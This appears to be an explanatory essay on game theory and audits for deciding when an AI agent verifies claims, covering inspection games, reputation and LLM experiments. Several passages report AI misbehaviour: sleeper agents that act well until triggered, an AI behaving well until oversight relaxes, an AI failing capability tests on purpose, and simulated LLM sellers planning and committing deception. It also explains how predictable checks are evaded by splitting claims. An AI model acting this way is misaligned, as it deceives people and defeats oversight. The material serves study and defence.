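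People in a laboratory experiment also departed from the theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, gave 196 people the roles of potential thieves and inspectors for 30 rounds. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Both thefts and inspections fell under the harsher punishment, and thefts responded more strongly. In theory, inspections should have fallen from 83% to 20% and thefts should have stayed at 50%. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't follow the strategic reasoning through to the end. An AI sender that has had thousands of practice rounds against the same agent might come closer to the theory than these people did.

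Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest another way penalties could work. They simulate populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates circle endlessly around the equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually wipes out one of the strategies. Crime is more likely to be the one that disappears if the penalty is either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime, so moderate penalties are the worst choice. These results assume that citizens only copy each other, so that nobody reinvents a crime once it has died out, which is hard to defend for email fraud.

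### Announcing a checking rate

An agent can do much better by committing to a checking rule, which means announcing it before the sender acts and then keeping to it. Suppose it announces that it will check 41% of claims, chosen at random. The sender's average payoff from a lie is now 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 30 = −0.5, so the sender tells the truth. The agent loses 0.41 per claim to checking and nothing to lies, compared with a total loss of 1 in equilibrium.

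The agent can reveal how often it checks, as long as it keeps secret which claims it will check. Knowing the rate doesn't help the sender, because it can't tell whether a particular claim is among the 41%. If it could, it would lie whenever no check was coming, and the agent would lose an average of 0.59 × 50, or 29.5 per claim, on top of what it loses by checking.

A sender can also learn from watching the checks. Suppose the agent can check two of a sender's next four claims, and the sender sees each check as it happens. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best random schedule for such cases, building on an idea about committed inspectors that von Stengel traces to Michael Maschler in 1966. With the figures used here, the agent should check the first claim with about 32% probability, then adjust the probability based on how many checks and claims remain. A sender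 who knows the schedule tells the truth while any checks are left. But about 21% of the time, the checks run out before the last claim, and the sender can then lie safely. If the sender couldn't see the checks, the agent could pick two of the four claims at random, and the resulting 50% chance of a check would deter lying on every claim.

Checking slightly too few claims is a much worse mistake than checking slightly too many. If the agent checks 39% of claims, a lie earns the sender 0.5 on average, so the sender always lies and the agent's loss jumps to about 31 per claim. If the agent checks 60%, it loses 0.6 per claim, which is still less than the loss of 1 in equilibrium. An agent with only a rough idea of g and f should therefore check at a rate well above its best estimate of the threshold.

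Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, find the same jump in a model of benefit claims. In their worked example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming the larger payment owes a penalty of 4. If the agency audits fewer than 25% of the larger claims, everyone claims the larger payment. Just above 25%, everyone tells the truth, and the agency's payoff rises from 0.25 to almost 1.875. The agency has no reason to audit claims for the smaller payment, since nobody gains by making one falsely. Das and colleagues also prove that an agency with too small an audit budget cannot prevent everyone from claiming the largest payment. The agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims that come in, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

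They also prove that a higher penalty can only help an auditor who commits, because the auditor can then audit less often with the same effect on applicants. This resolves much of the dispute about penalties. The next table keeps c = 1, L = 50 and g = 20.

| f | Lying rate in equilibrium | Checking rate in equilibrium | Cost per claim in equilibrium | Cost per claim with a committed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
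| 0 | At least 2% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2% | 80% | 1 | Just over 0.80 |
| 30 | 2% | 40% | 1 | Just over 0.40 |
| 180 | 2% | 10% | 1 | Just over 0.10 |

Committing is not worthwhile if fewer than 0.8% of senders would ever lie. An agent that accepts every claim then loses less than 0.4 per claim, and it should tolerate the occasional loss.

It is hard for the agent to keep checking at the announced rate. Once senders tell the truth, checks find nothing, and the agent could save 0.41 per claim by quietly stopping. If senders suspect that it will stop, the announcement will not deter them from lying. A software agent has an advantage over a human inspector because its developer can set the rate in ordinary code that the model cannot override, and can draw the random numbers where no sender can see them.

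An agent that checks at a fixed rate also can't use anything it learns later. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares a firm that commits in advance to how thoroughly it will verify a clean audit report with one that decides after receiving private information. Deciding later lets the firm use that information but gives up the deterrence that comes from committing in advance. An agent can get some of both benefits by committing to a minimum rate for all claims and checking more often when a claim looks odd.

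The way a developer rewards an agent can also affect how often senders lie. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that when an inspector moves first, stronger incentives for the inspector can lead to more offences. Suppose a developer gives an agent 5 points for every lie it exposes and deducts 1 point per check, but deducts nothing for the lies it misses. If the agent announces that it will check just under 40% of claims, senders always lie and it earns almost 1.6 points per claim. If it announces 41%, senders tell the truth and it loses 0.41 points per claim. A developer should therefore reward an agent for avoiding losses rather than for catching liars.

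### Setting different rates for different claims

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that can announce a separate audit rate for each kind of claim. In its running example, an applicant needs one more point for a loan. Earning a credential costs the applicant 0.6, inflating reported income costs 0.3, and inflating reported assets costs 0.2. An applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. With a 5% chance of being caught, inflating assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant does it. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

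Checking 20% of the time is enough to raise the cost of faking assets to 0.6, and 15% does the same for income, so the firm doesn't need to go as high as 40%. Applicants respond only to the rate multiplied by what they lose if caught, so a firm can get the same behaviour by replacing frequent checks with harsh penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the best rate for everyone together is the lowest one that deters, because real audits sometimes accuse honest people. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties.

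To deter lying with an imperfect check, the agent must penalise senders it has good reason to think are innocent. Suppose the check in the inspection game is right 95% of the time, and an honest sender whom it wrongly refutes also incurs the penalty f. The lowest rate of checking that deters lying rises to 43.5%. Out of 1,000 claims, all of them true, the agent checks 435, and about 22 fail. Because nobody lies, Bayes' rule gives zero probability that any of those 22 senders lied. But if the agent excuses them for that reason, lying becomes safe again. The need to penalise innocent senders is a strong argument for putting more resources into a reliable check, or for a second check before any penalty.

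There is some evidence that random checks work on AI senders. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes experiments with language-model agents that submit their reasoning as a list of checkable claims. A few random spot-checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did, but the results do not show the sharp threshold that the theory predicts. The paper attributes most of the effect to the agents having partly checkable claims to offer at all.

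### Senders with nothing to lose

All of this depends on the sender losing something when a lie is discovered. Someone who publishes an anonymous web page usually loses nothing. If one agent discovers that the page gives a false account number, the publisher can leave it up for the next visitor or put up another page. When the sender loses nothing, f = 0 and g/(g + f) = 1, so the agent can deter lies only by checking every claim, which takes as much work as it would without any announcement. Even then, the sender neither gains nor loses by lying, so it may still lie.

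Checking can still protect the agent from a false page, but one careful agent among thousands of careless ones has almost no effect on what the author writes. The agent's decision is therefore close to the earlier one with a fixed p, except that it should expect p to be high wherever a lie would be profitable. Lies are harder to deter when pages cost little to produce. If a page costs 1 to put up and an accepted lie on it earns the author 20, every visitor would have to check 95% of the time to remove the profit.

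It helps to deal with senders who have something at stake, such as a deposit, a contract that a court would enforce, or an account that took years to build up. Repeated dealings can also penalize lying, since a sender who is caught loses future business.

### Talk, evidence and audits in economics

Economists have studied communication with and without checks since the late 1970s. One extreme is cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose a seller knows a car's condition, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants the buyer to think it is 10 points better than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the buyer's estimate and the estimate that side wants.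 The buyer can't believe an exact figure, because the seller would inflate it, but can believe a choice between "below 30" and "above 30". A buyer who hears these estimates 15 and 65. A seller whose car is at exactly 30 would like the buyer to think 40, which is equally far from both, so sellers with worse cars prefer to say "below 30" and sellers with better ones prefer "above 30". If the seller wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the buyer can't learn anything from the messages.

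In disclosure problems, a sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why withholding evidence then reveals that it is unfavourable. The seller of the best car shows its inspection report. Buyers then assume that a seller who shows nothing has something less than the best, so the next-best seller shows a report too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that it can stop early if some sellers have no report, because buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad report or has none to show. An agent can apply the same logic to a supplier by asking for a document that every genuine supplier has and treating a refusal as bad news.

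AI agents are senders of this kind in some respects. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds on a model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a capable AI system can pretend to be less capable, but a weak one can't demonstrate skills it lacks. Passing a test is therefore good evidence of what an AI can do, but an AI that fails may have done so on purpose.

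Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification covers a case between the two extremes, in which the receiver can pay to find out the truth. A lender cannot see how much a borrower's project earned unless it pays for an inspection. Townsend found that the best contract looks much like ordinary debt. The borrower makes a fixed payment, and the lender inspects only if the borrower reports that it cannot pay. The lender therefore checks only the report that a dishonest borrower would want to make. For the agent that pays bills, this means checking the claim "we have changed banks" but not "our account is the same as before".

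In Townsend's basic contract, a report of inability to pay always leads to an inspection. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits generally do better, and that rewarding people who are found honest in an audit can help. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes related work from the same period by Border and Sobel, who chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from understating their wealth.

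*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies an audit company dealing with a bank that reports whether it is a high or a low type. The company does best by responding at random to one report and in a fixed way to the other. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal who can inspect agents but cannot use payments. With full commitment to a policy, the principal treats all the most efficient agents alike without inspecting them, excludes the least efficient, and inspects those in between at random, rewarding the ones who told the truth.

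### MixTalk

Most claims that an AI agent receives come mixed together, some easy to check and others impossible. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to test language models in this situation. One model, the sender, learns the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. Another model, the receiver, has tools that can check half of them. In the used-car version, the receiver can check the service record but not how much fuel the car uses on real roads. Other versions cover job applications and medical insurance claims.

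The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. It gains if the receiver estimates some attributes accurately and others as high as possible, and it pays a fee for each claim. The receiver can then make a limited number of checks, 2 to 4 in the small game and 3 to 8 in the large one, before it estimates every attribute. Each check has a price, and some give unreliable answers. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for that round, including what its honest claims would have earned, so f is well above zero.

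Mahmud and colleagues ran a tournament among five models, with 90 episodes for each pairing of sender and receiver at each game size. The ratings in the table are Bradley–Terry scores, which summarise how often each model did better than the others across both game sizes. The last three columns cover only the small game.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks | Score as receiver |
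|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

They conclude that skill at sending and skill at receiving are "largely inverse". This holds among the four models that reason before answering, where the rank correlation is −0.8. But GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason first, came last in both roles, and including it brings the correlation to about +0.1. Four models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

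The receivers' scores also depend little on how well they detect lies. A receiver's score is roughly its accuracy minus a penalty for its checks. In the small game, accuracy ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, while the penalties ranged from 0.28 to 1.03. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the others, but its penalty was two to four times as large. The large game shows the same pattern, so good receivers differed from the rest mostly by skipping unnecessary checks.

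Lying did not help senders much either. GPT-4.1 mini, which told no lies, averaged 0.46 as a sender across both game sizes, compared with 0.52 for Grok and Kimi. Gemini lied and averaged 0.45, partly because it left out a lot and wrote unconvincing statements. Kimi's bold lies worked well in the small game. In the large game, receivers had more checks and exposed Kimi more often, and Grok overtook it.

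In the small game, Kimi was the best sender against Gemini and Gemini was the best receiver against Kimi, so that pairing was stable. The large game had no stable pairing. The best sender depended on the receiver and the best receiver on the sender, in a cycle involving Grok, Kimi, GPT-5 mini and Gemini. The inspection game has a similar cycle when both sides make fixed choices.

Mahmud and colleagues then reran the pairing of Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two extreme conditions. Under cheap talk, where claims were free and all checks were switched off, Grok lied and exaggerated far more. Under disclosure, where the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender mentioned, Grok nearly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk, where the receiver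 also became more likely to doubt true claims.

If Milgrom's argument applies, leaving things out should not have worked so well. But the receivers in the main tournament hardly held silence against the sender. In the small game, they estimated missing attributes at most slightly below the average, and in the large game Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini put them at about the average. This may be partly sensible, because a sender in MixTalk pays for each claim and could stay silent to save money. Still, the results suggest that an agent should ask what an honest sender would have mentioned.

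### A playbook from the tournament

Mahmud and colleagues also used the tournament to produce advice for receivers, with a method they call Tournament Oracle Policy Distillation. For each episode and sender, they picked the highest-scoring receiver, giving priority to episodes in which the sender had also done well, since those senders were the hardest to handle. They then calculated how often the winning receivers checked each attribute that the sender had made a claim about, and how much they spent on checks in total. They put these figures in another receiver's prompt, along with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average. The model needed no further training.

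They tried this playbook on Grok, which was accurate as a receiver but checked too much. Its average score rose by only 0.8% in the small game but by 6.5% in the large one, where the cost of its checks also fell by 18.7% without making its estimates less accurate. Regret measures how far a receiver falls short of the best receiver in the tournament against the most difficult sender. Grok's regret fell by 5.1% in the small game and 23.6% in the large one.

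These gains come from checking less, and the test could not measure how senders would respond to that, because Grok with the playbook received messages the five senders had already written during the tournament. In the inspection game, an agent that cuts its checking rate from 41% to 39% saves 0.02 per claim until senders notice, and then loses about 30. A fair test of the playbook would let the senders play again, preferably after seeing which attributes it leaves unchecked.

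## Checking less as trust builds up

A supplier makes many small claims, such as that a delivery has arrived or that a price has gone up. If it makes 100 claims a year and each check costs $20, checking them all costs $2,000. An agent that checks the first 20, finds them all true and then checks one in ten of the rest spends $560. Estimates based on the supplier's track record support checking less, but they assume its honesty won't change. A supplier that knows a good record brings fewer checks has a reason to tell the truth for now and lie later, when a claim is worth a lot.

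### Friends, enemies and the first lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that depends on a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. The receiver doesn't know which, and can learn only from what the sender does. In each round the sender reports a fact, the receiver acts on the report as far as it trusts the sender, and then finds out whether the report was true. A true report raises trust, because friends always tell the truth and enemies only sometimes do. A false report shows that the sender is an enemy, and the receiver stops listening. An enemy can therefore deceive the receiver only once, and has to choose when.

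*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses a version that is easy to calculate. The sender reports whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and the receiver picks any value from 0 to 1. The receiver's loss is the square of its error, and an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. Suppose there are two rounds, the second counts five times as much as the first, and half of all senders are friends. In equilibrium, enemies lie in the first round 37% of the time. Out of 200 senders, all 100 friends and 63 of the 100 enemies tell the truth in the first round, so a true report raises the probability that the sender is a friend from 50% to 100/163, or 61%. Those 63 enemies all lie in the second round.

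The 37% is the rate of early lying at which an enemy does equally well by lying now or later. If no enemy lied early, receivers would believe every first report, and an enemy would gain by lying at once. If all enemies lied early, a true first report would prove that the sender was a friend, and an enemy would gain by waiting to lie.

When the second round counts 20 times as much as the first, enemies lie in the first round only 15% of the time, so a true first report raises the probability that the sender is a friend only to 54%. A clean record on small claims is therefore weaker evidence when the sender knows a big claim is coming.

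People seem to miss that a source can build trust by telling the truth and then lie when it matters most. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, senders and receivers played 20 rounds in pairs, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people, who receivers knew lied about half the time overall. Roughly 27% of senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, more than the equilibrium allows, and they did better than the other human senders. The researchers' explanation is that most receivers assumed a human was equally likely to lie in every round. On that assumption, four true reports raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to 80%, so a lie in the fifth round looks only 10% likely. An agent that gives each source a fixed error rate would make the same mistake.

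Ettinger and Jehiel recount how German counter-intelligence used this tactic in the Second World War. It captured radio operators from a Soviet spy network and kept sending Moscow accurate reports, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study intelligence sources, note that in equilibrium trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

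### How much trust is safe

The largest lie that an ongoing relationship can deter is one worth as much to the sender as staying honest. Suppose an honest sender earns h per round and values each round at d times the one before it, where d is a discount factor below 1. Staying honest is then worth h + dh + d²h + … = h/(1 − d). With h = 1 and d = 0.95, that is 20.

Now suppose that the sender could gain G from a lie, and that the agent checks with probability q. A check exposes the lie before the agent acts on it, so the lie is worth (1 − q)G on average. The relationship ends in either case, because the agent discovers an unchecked lie once the loss appears. The sender stays honest as long as

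(1 − q)G ≤ h/(1 − d)

Trust is safe up to G = 20 without checks, and up to G = 40 if the agent checks half the time. For example, if a supplier earns $1,000 a month from the company, the relationship is worth $20,000 to it. If it could gain $40,000 by billing for goods it never sent, the agent needs to check such bills at least half the time.

Some lies never come to light unless somebody checks, such as a small overstatement of quality. The sender then keeps the relationship after an unchecked lie, and the condition becomes

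(1 − q)[G + dh/(1 − d)] ≤ h/(1 − d)

| Chance of a check | Largest safe G if the loss reveals the lie | Largest safe G if only a check reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 40 | 21 |
| 75% | 80 | 61 |
| 90% | 200 | 181 |

Checks make the largest proportional difference for lies that leave no trace. Without checks, the sender would tell any such lie that gained it more than one honest round.

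Neither condition depends on the sender's record. A long record makes it more likely that the sender is a friend, but it doesn't deter an enemy. This matters because it is natural to reward a good record by raising the sender's limit and reducing the checks at the same time. Suppose an agent raises the largest claim it will accept from 30 to 100 and cuts its checking from 50% to 10%. The average value of a lie rises from 15 to 90, while the relationship is still worth 20. To accept claims of up to 100 and still deter an enemy, the agent would have to check 80% of them. A developer therefore has to set the limit and the rate of checking together. An agent that controls the stakes can also start small. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this arrangement for repeated cheap talk.

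G must include everything the sender can take before the agent discovers the lying. If discovery takes three rounds, the sender can lie three times, and the largest lie the agent can safely leave unchecked each round falls from 20 to 7.

The calculation also assumes that the sender is really the supplier. A fraudster who breaks into a supplier's mailbox benefits from its good record but gains nothing from its future sales, so the right-hand side is zero. The agent should therefore keep checking requests to change the supplier's bank account, however long the supplier has been reliable.

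### Near a known last round

If both sides know when the relationship will end, honesty loses value as the end approaches. With n rounds left, honesty is worth h(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). The table again uses h = 1 and d = 0.95, with a lie worth 20.

| Rounds left | Value of staying honest | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.5 | 8% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 95% |

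Guarding only the final round isn't enough. Suppose a lie is worth 10 and the agent never checks. The sender waits until the last round to lie, because one more honest round followed by a lie is worth 1 + 0.95 × 10, or 10.5. If the agent guards the last round, the sender lies in the one before it, and each additional guarded round moves the lie one round earlier. This stops when 14 rounds are left, because staying honest to the end is then worth about 10.2, more than the lie. The agent therefore has to guard the last 13 rounds, whether the contract runs for 20 rounds or 1,000.

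Reputation theory has a similar theorem. In the chain-store paradox, an established firm faces a series of possible competitors and would lose money by fighting any of them. It won't fight the last one, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first, so its threats deter no one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) explains that if there is even a small chance that the firm is of a type that always fights, competitors stay out in all but a fixed number of final rounds, however long the series is.

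An agent can avoid the problem by leaving the end date open. If each round has a 5% chance of being the last, and the sender cares about later rounds as much as the present one, d stays at 0.95 and so does the limit. But a supplier close to bankruptcy knows its last round is near, and the agent probably doesn't know this.

### When occasional checking spreads

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) used a simulation of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether agents that relax their checks would survive among cheats. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. An agent can find out what its partner did only by checking, which takes 0.25 points off its score by default.

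The trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat. It cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move, and it checks that move every round. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy always cooperates and checks in only 25% of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good. Another strategy exploits this by cooperating until the partner trusts it and defecting from then on. The remaining strategies are plain tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. In a population of 100, agents tended to copy whoever earned more, and occasionally one tried a new strategy.

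The trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3. Plain tit-for-tat became less common as this reduction grew, because it checks every round. When the reduction was very large, most of the population always defected.

In Han and colleagues' formulas, an exploiter's payoff depends heavily on how often trusting agents still check. Over 50 rounds, two trusting agents that check 25% of the time earn about 46 each, while an exploiter facing one of them earns about 10. If trusting agents check only 1% of the time, two of them earn 49 each and the exploiter earns 78. An intermediate rate worked best in the simulations. When checks lowered payoffs only slightly and trusting agents seldom made them, adding the trusting strategy and its exploiter to the population reduced cooperation, because plain tit-for-tat was already keeping cheats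 out.

Trust also spread more easily in long relationships with moderate stakes. In games of about 20 rounds, most agents always defected when the stakes were a tenth of the default, because the payoff lost to checking was too large compared with what cooperation earned. At 1,000 times the default, exploiters took over. Longer games widened the range of stakes in which trust did well, because more rounds of cooperation could make up for an early loss. These results somewhat understate how well trust can do, because the exploiter always knows exactly when its partner will start checking less.

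Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) added accidental defections in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. Two tit-for-tat agents can retaliate against each other for many rounds after one mistake, while a trusting agent often fails to notice the mistake and keeps cooperating. Trust increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma most when agents made mistakes 2–3% of the time. This advantage is doubtful for an agent that pays bills, because overlooking a payment to the wrong account doesn't recover the money.

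They also tried two games in which cheating is less tempting or less harmful. Cutting the remaining checks from 25% to 4% raised cooperation in those games but lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. In both studies, the threshold and the checking rate are fixed and an agent never regains lost trust, so neither study shows what rule would emerge if agents could adjust these.

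### Sellers in a simulated market

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an online market in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality therefore made $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and left ratings, which appeared after a delay.

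Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them to see whether they intended to exploit five known weaknesses of rating systems.

| Weakness | Rate of intent |
|---|---|
| Cheating just before leaving the market | 100% |
| Starting again under a new identity | 63% |
| Cheating in early rounds, before ratings exist | 43% |
| Earning ratings on small sales, then cheating on large ones | 23% |
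| Cheating while bad ratings are delayed | 16% |

The plan to cheat at the end fits the theory, and people do it too. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay, where negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left. But the table records what its sellers said they would do. Their instructions told them to maximise profit over a stated number of rounds and allowed them to advertise any quality.

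Their actions were milder. About 46 of the 357 sales in an average run, or 13%, were low-quality goods sold as high-quality. That is surprisingly few, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, and a bad rating never lost anyone a sale. A seller interested only in profit should have cheated in every round. The simulation is therefore evidence that models recognise the weak points of a reputation system without being told to exploit them, but it can't show how well ratings restrain a seller who needs good ones to make sales.

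Lei and colleagues also tested a market in which sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Cheating is less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. False sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, and both sides earned more. A deposit works as well in the last round as in the first, because the penalty is immediate and doesn't depend on losing future sales. Deposits were less effective when the researchers introduced a price war. Each run then had about 8 false sales with deposits and 10 without, a small difference for five runs of each.

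### Scores that rise slowly and fall fast

A team of AI agents can keep a trust score for each member. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed such scores to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. The score is a version of the beta estimate:

trust = α/(α + β)

A safe action adds 1 to α, or more if the task is critical. An unsafe action adds a multiple of that amount to β. If the multiple is 10, an agent with 20 safe actions and one unsafe one scores 20/30, or 67%, instead of the 95% that equal weights would give. It needs another 170 safe actions to reach 95%.

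In the full system, a small model screens every instruction that one agent sends another and passes doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents. The jurors' votes count in proportion to their trust scores and stated confidence. If an agent's trust score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a clean copy.

On programming tasks mixed with attacks, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence called AgentShield. A rule that cut agents off after a single failed check blocked slightly more, 94.8%, but the team completed only 66.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust. Much of the protection came from the screening and the jury, since the system still blocked about 80% of attacks on average without the evolving scores. The scores raised the share of attacks blocked by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the models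 and the software, and reduced false alarms from about 6.6% to 2.4%.

These results don't show that an agent can safely check less, because the system screens every instruction regardless of the sender's score. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the screening and voting add delay and expense, and that malicious jurors could protect one another.

Another weakness of the formula is that an agent with more safe actions can get away with more unsafe ones. With a multiple of 10, an agent with 20 safe actions falls below 0.3 after 5 unsafe ones, but an agent with 200 safe actions can commit 46 unsafe ones before the system cuts it off. Giving older actions less weight would limit this. In the researchers' own example, a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the system didn't remove the attacker until turn 69.

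New agents start with the maximum score of 1.0. That is reasonable for a clean copy that the system has made itself, but it would let an outside sender with a damaged score return to the maximum by opening a new account. Most of the simulated sellers were already planning to start again under a new name.

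## How senders can exploit a predictable checking rule

A sender can avoid checks by making small claims if the agent checks only large ones, or by writing carefully if it checks only odd-looking ones. The thresholds for a single check assume that p is the same on both sides, but once senders know the rule, false claims collect on the side the agent doesn't check.

### Splitting a large claim into small ones

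In the worked example with p = 0.1, the agent accepts any claim with a possible loss below about 31. A sender who wants to take 300 can make ten linked claims with a possible loss of 30 each, such as ten invoices for one delivery that never happened. The expected cost is 3.0 for accepting one of these claims and 3.1 for checking it, so an agent that looks at each claim separately accepts all ten.

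The ten claims are true or false together, so one check covers them all. Accepting the set has an expected loss of 30. If declining means a loss of 10 per claim, checking once has an expected loss of 22: 1 for the check, 3 for the chance that it confirms a false set, and 18 for the chance that it refutes the set and the agent declines. The advantage of checking grows as senders learn the threshold. If half of such sets are false, the expected loss is 150 for accepting and 66 for checking.

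People respond to thresholds in this way. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose which contractors to consider for contracts below certain values. Construction and service contracts then bunched just below those values, and goods contracts did so to a lesser degree.

The usual defence is to add up linked claims, but the agent has to choose the period. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, describes customers who deposit amounts such as $9,900 on several days. Banks don't have to combine deposits made on different business days for the report, though the law still treats the pattern as evasion. Similarly, a sender who takes 30 a day can take 900 in a month without exceeding a daily limit of 31.

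Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a day. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below $50,000, the limit on single orders let all of it through. A $250,000 cap on the running total across all the agents let through $459,000, however small the pieces. The total counted each purchase at 52% of its value, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover, so the cap left room for about $481,000 of purchases.

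A running total also blocks legitimate business. When a price alert made all fifty agents want to buy at once, it admitted only 14% of the extra purchases, some of which were presumably sensible. The company still needed some limit, because without one the agents reached 2.4 times its tolerance on average, even with no attacker. Stopping the agents only after losses appeared worked less well than the running total. When the company saw the losses late, the agents reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

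Payment systems for AI agents often have no limit on total spending. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, explains that authorisation rules limit the amount and recipient of each transaction, so a series of valid payments can still exceed what the user intended. Limits on single actions are even weaker when agents can give other agents the power to act. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) shows that if this power spreads fast enough, some risk of harm remains however small the risk of each action. Wang proposes a single risk budget for the whole tree of agents. The budget shrinks each time another agent gains the power to do something irreversible.

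The agent can also check some small claims at random. If it checks 10% of them, it has a 65% chance of checking at least one of the ten linked claims. Splitting the same 300 into a hundred claims of 3 raises that chance above 99.99%, so the sender does worse by splitting more finely. The checks cost an average of 0.1 per small claim, plus the cost of occasional false alarms. When a check exposes a lie, the agent should go back and check the sender's other claims, or it will recover only a tenth of the loss.

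### Claims that raise no doubt

In the earlier example with 5 false claims in 1,000, checking only the 50 odd-looking claims caught 4 of the 5 and gave a total loss of 100, compared with 250 for accepting everything. Now suppose that dishonest senders learn to write consistently and confidently, so their lies no longer look odd. The 46 odd-looking claims that remain are all true. Checking them adds 46 to the 250 lost by accepting all five lies, for a total of 296, which is worse than never checking.

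A model's own confidence is also a weak trigger for checking. Wang and colleagues use it as only one input to their estimate of p, because models tend to be overconfident and can be confidently wrong.

Some dishonest senders use their real identity. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, describes a seller that has the correct web domain, the correct payment address and a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price. Checks on the seller's identity don't catch the overcharge because the identity is genuine.

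*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models that bought financial data from simulated sellers, using very small amounts of real money. The models accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5%). Comparing the two prices would have exposed the overcharge each time, but an agent that checks only when something looks suspicious has no reason to compare them.

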